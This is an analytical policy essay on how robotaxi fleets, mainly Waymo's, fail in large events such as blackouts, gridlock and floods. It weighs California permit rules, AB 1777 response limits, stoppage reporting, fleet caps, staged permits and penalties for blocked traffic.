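The July 4 gridlock in San Francisco was the first large public test of Waymo's new arrangements, but it tested only some of them. Crowds, closed roads and flat batteries stopped the cars that night, so the event tested Waymo's incident team, its coordination with the city and its recovery crews, with poor results. Two other measures, marking a region as blacked out and watching for requests about dead signals, could not help because they are useful only when traffic signals lose power. The surge staff may also have had little to do, because an agent cannot move a car that has no room to move.

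Seven weeks before the fireworks, Waymo had told state regulators about its procedures for major disruptions. They include incident response teams, operational changes and messages to riders, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The document also mentions a new tool that lets support staff send a replacement Waymo when a trip ends early. This helps when one car fails, but in a traffic jam or blackout the replacement would probably get stuck too.

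The November flood tested both early withdrawal and an earlier software update. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its cars' software after the flood recall, but that one later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In San Francisco, several cars blocked intersections, apparently because they couldn't drive through the water or were avoiding it. If the update made the cars more cautious, it may have reduced the danger to them but made them more likely to block traffic. Waymo's pause on November 23 avoided both problems by taking the cars off the road.

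Neither event is known to have sent hundreds of cars to dark signals at the same time. Waymo's own description of its update is still the main evidence that the next large blackout would go better.

### Testing a small fleet as if it were large

A pilot could rehearse a large fleet's backlog in one evening by using the staffing ratio planned for full scale, with a human monitor in each car to keep the streets clear. This works because, once all the agents are busy, the delay depends on the number of cars per agent and not on the size of the fleet. Under the blackout example's assumptions, 12 cars and one agent produce a delay of 21 minutes, almost the same as 800 cars and 70 agents. The operator would learn how its agents handle outdated requests and how long a manager takes to suspend service.

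On a quiet day, a pilot with the same staffing ratio as the large fleet looks worse than the large fleet would. Under the normal-day assumptions, about a third of requests arrive while the agent is busy when one agent covers 43 cars, but almost none arrive while all 70 agents are busy when they cover 3,000 cars. So the exercise is useful mainly for surges.

The operator can also flood the queue with recorded requests from a past surge, without putting real cars in anyone's way. Software companies use a similar practice called chaos engineering, which Netflix made well known. Their engineers deliberately switch off working servers to see whether the rest of the system keeps running.

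Operators can also deliberately cut the cars' communications. A pilot with 30 cars might wait years for a real network failure, which would then provide only 30 tests. If 30 cars with monitors each lose their connection ten times in a night, the operator gets 300 tests. If the cars reach the kerb every time, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 percent, but in a fleet of 800, up to 8 cars could still stop in a live lane. Eight such nights without a failure would reduce that number to one.

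An operator needs to simulate the whole fleet to learn what happens when 800 cars look for a parking space at once, because these exercises don't show it. While a single-car simulation tests driving in many different scenes, a fleet simulation puts hundreds of cars on one street map, with a shared queue of agents, limited kerb space and tow trucks that sit in the same traffic. The earlier study of remotely driven trucks used a simple version of this method. An operator should first check its model against a real event. Waymo could use the December blackout, which required 62 manual retrievals. If the model predicts 500, it is missing something important.

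City agencies have to take part in some of these exercises, because they close the streets and call the hotline. In a co-written 2025 paper, Wansley argues that officials should require companies to join simulated emergencies rather than wait for a real one to find out whether the companies can meet their obligations, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A year earlier, a federal advisory committee that has since been disbanded recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies, Smith notes. Koopman wants regulators to demand some proof that a company can handle an earthquake, the Cyprus Mail reports. An announced exercise is weaker proof than it looks, because the company can bring in extra agents for the day.

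### Growing in steps

An operator that adds cars in steps can look for trouble before the fleet gets large. If each step doubles the fleet and lasts three months, going from 30 cars to 960 takes five steps, or 15 months. Tesla's fleet has doubled roughly every two and a half months since its pilot began, so this schedule would not be much slower.

At each step of a fleet's expansion, the operator should count stoppage events per mile. The California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged in its decision on new reporting requirements that the state's reporting rules for pilots and commercial services did not originally require details of such stops. Doubling the fleet and its mileage doubles the stoppages and leaves the rate per mile unchanged, unless cars get in each other's way, which raises the rate. Suppose a fleet has 200 stoppages in the month before a doubling and 480 in the month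 after, instead of the expected 400. If the stoppages were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so the operator should find the cause before adding more cars.

The exercises could supply other criteria, such as a maximum wait for an answer in a staged surge or a maximum number of cars left in a live lane after a communications test. The company should write down the criteria, and what it will do if it misses one, before each step, because managers who have already bought the next thousand cars will find it easy to explain away a bad month.

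Slow growth alone won't reveal the events that stop a whole fleet. If a city has one such event every five years on average, the chance of meeting one during a three-month stage of growth is about 5 percent. The operator therefore has to repeat the exercises at every new fleet size, because a kerb that had room for 120 cars may not have room for 240.

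## Rules that depend on the size of the fleet

California doesn't require an operator to get a new permit when it adds driverless cars to its fleet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether these cars may use public roads, and its permits depend mainly on where, when and how fast the cars drive. An operator can still repeat its emergency exercises every time its fleet doubles.

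### What a permit covers

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced the current rules on April 28, 2026. A robotaxi company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. At the pace of Waymo's cars in February 2026, a 30-car pilot would cover 50,000 miles in about nine days. If a kind of event never happened in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at one per 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week could have up to 240 such events a week.

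The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the DMV approves the application, the permit doesn't expire. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need an amended application: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, new days or hours, a new vehicle model, and the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather. The number of cars isn't on the list, so a company could go from 30 cars to 3,000 in the same part of San Francisco under the same permit. But a company that tests cars with safety drivers has to file a revised application and pay $70 when it adds vehicles.

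California's DMV could require a new approval whenever a company's fleet outgrows the size the company told it to expect. The DMV already collects some of the information such a rule would need. Under its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the description of the safety case must cover remote assistance response times and how the company tests its incident plans, and it may also include the expected fleet size.

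Extra test miles would prove little at that point. The DMV asks for 25,000 test miles with other amendments, and Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about an hour. A staged surge of requests, a communications test and a simulation of the larger fleet would provide much better evidence.

### Who wants a size-dependent rule

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, proposed something similar in a February 13, 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service. Each company would write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet and consult the affected agencies on the draft. It would give local authorities the number, duration and location of its stoppage events on request. It would also join tabletop exercises, as well as on-road exercises where an agency wanted them, and update the plan as its fleet or service area grew.

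The city wants these duties to grow in proportion to the fleet, which may be too lenient. Doubling the number of cars on the same streets creates about four times as many pairs that can block each other, so doubling the number of tow trucks could fall well short. The queue for remote agents can also grow from nothing to hundreds of cars once the fleet passes its saturation point.

San Francisco also had a practical reason for wanting repeated approvals, because it has found that companies work most closely with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. If a permit never expires and doesn't limit the number of cars, there are few such decisions.

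The Cyprus Mail reported that, after the December 2025 blackout, Koopman and Cummings both called for further permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure the company can handle a large-scale failure. The article gives no threshold. A threshold would work best as a number of cars per city, not a national total. Even then, five companies with 300 cars each could all stay below a threshold of 500 while putting 1,500 cars on the same streets. They would compete for the same tow trucks and kerb space, so each company's plan has to allow for the others' cars.

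A regulator could also let a company run as many cars as it can show it could manage in a blackout, rather than set a fixed limit. In the earlier example, 70 agents reach their saturation point at 175 cars if each car needs help every 3 minutes. If better software increases that interval to 30 minutes, the same agents can support 1,120 cars. The company could then be allowed a larger fleet if it hired more agents or improved its cars.

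A few weeks after the July 4 gridlock, Mayor Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." According to KQED, he wants companies to prove before deployment that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns. A company with 30 cars might pass such a test because only two of them were near the crowd, so it would need to retake the test as its fleet grew. Lurie can't impose this requirement himself, because the state regulates driverless cars and the city has little authority over them.

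### Thirty seconds to reach a person

California now limits how long an emergency worker waits for a robotaxi company. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1777, written by San Francisco Democrat Phil Ting, into law on September 27, 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). Its emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

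*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (AGORA, 2024) requires a company with driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever a car is on a public road. A remote human operator who knows the situation of all the company's cars must pick up within 30 seconds. Each robotaxi also needs a two-way voice device that lets an official beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. In both cases the operator must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs. If a car has manual controls, police and firefighters must get access to them in an emergency.

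The DMV's version of the phone rule is a little looser than the statute. It lets "remote operations support personnel" answer, a category that includes customer support, and separately requires the company to have people who can get the car moved. The statute doesn't allow those roles to be split this way. Under the DMV's rule, a dispatcher might reach someone at once during a surge but still have to wait for someone who can get the car moved.

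The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials, not to calls from passengers or confirmation requests from the cars. The 53-minute call during the blackout would now break the law, but a car could still wait 20 minutes at a dark intersection for an agent without breaking this rule.

Meeting the phone rule should cost little. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours that day, totalling 156 minutes, so on average about half a call was in progress at any moment. If three people had been reserved for the line and the calls had come at random, fewer than 2 percent would have had to wait. Emergency calls come in clusters, so the line might need more people, but even six would be a small addition to Waymo's staff.

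A similar limit on the cars' own requests would be far more demanding. In the example of 800 cars in a blackout, holding the average wait to 30 seconds would take about 291 agents instead of 70. Alternatively, the company could keep its 70 agents if each car needed help only about every 20 minutes. Such a limit becomes harder to meet as the fleet grows, so a regulator would not have to choose a fleet size. But the company could also meet the limit by letting cars make riskier crossings without asking, so a regulator would have to monitor errors as well as waiting times.

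### Two minutes to clear a zone

AB 1777 also lets emergency officials send a geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the cars don't have to be out by then.

The California DMV's announcement describes a stronger duty, under which cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. But companies and others objected that the draft rules went beyond the statute. The department agreed and changed its definition to match the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

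During the blackout, a Waymo car was blocking Grant Avenue 11 minutes after the city told the companies to avoid the Chinatown fire. If Waymo had redirected its fleet within two minutes, a car still on its way would probably have stayed out, but a car already stuck there waiting for an agent could have received the order and been unable to leave.

Companies certify under penalty of perjury that they meet these requirements. The phone rule is unusually easy for outsiders to check because a city's dispatchers have their own records of when they called and when somebody answered, but only the company knows how long its cars waited for agents.

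AB 1777 also bars the DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or letting a company expand into new conditions or areas, without a certificate of compliance. This requirement gives the department little control over a company that only adds cars, because its deployment permit never comes up for renewal.

The July 4 gridlock happened three days after the provisions took effect. Answering the phone quickly would have done little to help the Waymo cars with dead batteries, which needed a tow truck that could get through the traffic.

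### Remote staff and stalled cars

The April rules also set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff. These may reduce mistakes like the one in Austin, where an agent failed to recognise a loading school bus, but they wouldn't shorten a queue of 600 cars.

The rules also require a company to use a redundant communications network and explain what its cars do if the link fails. The company must also describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure, which includes moving out of the active lanes "to the extent practicable". This requirement resembles the minimum standard that Smith proposed, but it applies to a failure of the driving system, so it may not cover a car that pauses in a lane to have a decision checked.

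California has two official counts of stalled cars, and they can differ widely for the same night. The Commission counts stoppage events, which are stops of at least two minutes, including those that end with remote advice. The California DMV counts only "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely.

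The DMV's measure would have missed at least 1,530 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events in the blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. Even a car that held up a bus for 40 minutes would not be counted if it then drove on after remote advice. The DMV's measure does include one kind of case that the Commission's leaves out, in which a police officer moves a car out of a lane after 90 seconds.

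Neither count shows how much of the street the cars blocked, or for how long. If the 1,593 stops averaged three minutes, the cars stood still for a total of about 80 hours. If the stops averaged 20 minutes, the total was 531 hours. A regulator that collected the total time cars spent stopped in traffic lanes could distinguish a nuisance from a serious failure.

### The dispute over stoppage data

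The Commission opened rulemaking R.25-08-013 in August 2025 to update its rules for driverless passenger service. The commissioner in charge, Matthew Baker, said that the last such proceeding took more than a dozen years and that this one should be much shorter. In February 2026, the parties were still arguing over what the rulemaking should cover. Waymo wanted an early decision to let teenagers ride alone, while San Francisco wanted disaster planning to come early.

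At the January 9 hearing, Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, told the judge, Robert Mason, that the number of stopped cars was a trade secret because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals and learn how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Mason replied that the Commission had not yet ruled on such claims (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026).

When Waymo later released the total, it reserved the right to keep similar figures secret in future. It also opposed making a general list of which data are public, which it called time-consuming, and asked that any list apply only to future reports. San Francisco wants the Commission to settle the matter early, because ride-hailing companies have been litigating the same arguments for over a decade.

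Waymo's argument for confidentiality has some merit for live data, which could show a competitor where demand is high. It is much weaker for data about a car that stood in a public intersection months ago. The Commission could publish the locations and durations of stoppages after a delay and give emergency planners the details sooner. The case for keeping request rates and staffing levels confidential is stronger because they reveal more about how the business works, though regulators still need them.

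In its January filing, Waymo also opposed a fixed response time for passengers who contact customer support. It argued that staffing and response times will vary as fleets grow and the cars become able to handle more problems without help. It would prefer that companies state their expected response times in their safety plans. Regulators could then at least compare the expected times with the actual ones, provided the company also reports those.

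Waymo also wants companies with at least three years of driverless service to report once a year instead of every quarter, which conflicts with a rule based on fleet size. The longest-established company is likely to have one of the largest fleets, and Waymo reportedly plans to grow from 8,000 cars to 20,000 during 2027. An annual report could describe a fleet less than half the size of the one on the road when regulators read it.

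### Federal and Chinese responses

The federal government regulates vehicle safety but largely leaves remote assistance to the companies' judgement. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said his planned bill would set standards for where remote agents work, what qualifications they have and how long signals take to reach them, and would require detailed reports. These reports could finally show how often cars need help. The limits on location and signal delay would have made little difference in the blackout, because the cars were waiting for an agent to become free.

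A separate proposal in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, aims to speed up deployment through federal safety standards and strengthen the federal road safety agency, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Federal vehicle safety rules override California's law where the two conflict. Depending on its wording, a national standard that covered only how one car drives could therefore leave fleet-wide failures to the states or prevent the states from acting on them.

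Chinese authorities responded to the Wuhan outage much more forcefully. They reportedly stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars for several months, whereas Waymo was back on San Francisco's streets the day after the blackout there. Apollo Go's gradual return to Wuhan resembles a staged permit, which might have done more good before the outage. A company that grows without such a permit risks a long halt like this one.

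### Which rule would have helped

The following table compares the main tools on three large failures. The entries for Wuhan assume that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which is likely but unconfirmed.

| Rule | San Francisco blackout | July 4 gridlock | Wuhan outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on cars in a city | Shorter queue for agents | Fewer cars in the jam | Fewer stopped cars |
| Staged permit with exercises | Likely to reveal the backlog in advance | Might reveal the slow towing | Likely to reveal the fault if the exercise cut the connection |
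| 30-second limit for officials | Faster help for blocked crews | Little effect on flat batteries | Little effect without contact |
| Time limit on cars' requests | Much less waiting | Little effect, as cars had no room | No effect |
| Public stoppage reports | Smaller outages might have shown the pattern | Blackout data might have improved the plan | Earlier stalls might have prompted questions |
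| Penalties for blocking traffic | A reason to suspend service sooner | A reason to keep low batteries away | A reason to make cars pull over |

A cap helps in all three cases, but it reduces service most on ordinary days. In the blackout example, a limit of 175 cars would leave as many moving as a fleet of 800, but it would also take 625 cars off the streets every day the lights work. A temporary cap for a storm or a fireworks show would avoid most of that loss, but it can't help with an unexpected outage.

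California law already lets the DMV regulate the total number of driverless cars on public roads, and the department's new rules let it reduce a company's daily fleet in a particular area after a problem. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if there is an imminent hazard, which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Empty robotaxis filling a street may not meet that definition until one of them delays an ambulance.

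Penalties are less developed. Police can now give a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that keeping track of violations may be enough, depending on what happens next. At the January hearing, unions representing ride-hailing drivers asked the Commission for graded penalties, from limits on the hours or weather in which cars can operate to suspension of a permit.

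A charge for each minute a car blocks traffic would grow with the harm. At a hypothetical $10 a minute, the blackout's stoppages would have cost Waymo about $48,000 if they averaged three minutes and $319,000 if they averaged 20. Both sums exceed the $19,000 estimated earlier for keeping 16 tow trucks ready for a shift. But Waymo says many of the stops had ordinary causes, so it would contest a large share of the bill. Calculating the charge would also require the duration data that Waymo has kept confidential.

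Staged permits seem the best of these tools for preventing failures, because the company has to find its weak points before it deploys the larger fleet. They depend on honest exercises, and a regulator with little experience of fleet operations could approve a poor exercise.

### What it costs to hold a fleet back

Companies can reply that every delay leaves more driving to people, who crash more often. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every five million miles. If a permit review holds back 500 cars for three months, and each would have driven Waymo's usual mileage, those cars miss about 8.7 million miles. If Waymo's cars have 94 percent fewer of these crashes, as the company claims, the delay would lead to about 1.6 extra serious-injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because robotaxis also drive empty and some of their riders would otherwise take a bus or walk.

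The calculation is a good argument against slow reviews but a weaker one against the exercises themselves. Under current rules, the DMV can take 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to list its faults, or about 12 weeks in all. A company can test its planned staffing ratio with a few monitored cars while it waits for new vehicles, so a prompt review might cause no delay. Waymo says the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The July 4 gridlock had different causes, which makes it harder to rely on fixes made after each event.

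A company with cars in 15 cities also has good reason to want one set of rules. Fifteen definitions of a stoppage would add paperwork and make the cities' figures impossible to compare. The industry has already persuaded the DMV to align its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants with SAE J3016. Local conditions still matter, since the Presidio has few exits and Phoenix has wide roads. A single state or national rule could account for them with one formula based on the number of cars in each city and how quickly the company can clear them from the streets. Waymo would then need a much larger emergency operation in San Francisco than in Denver.
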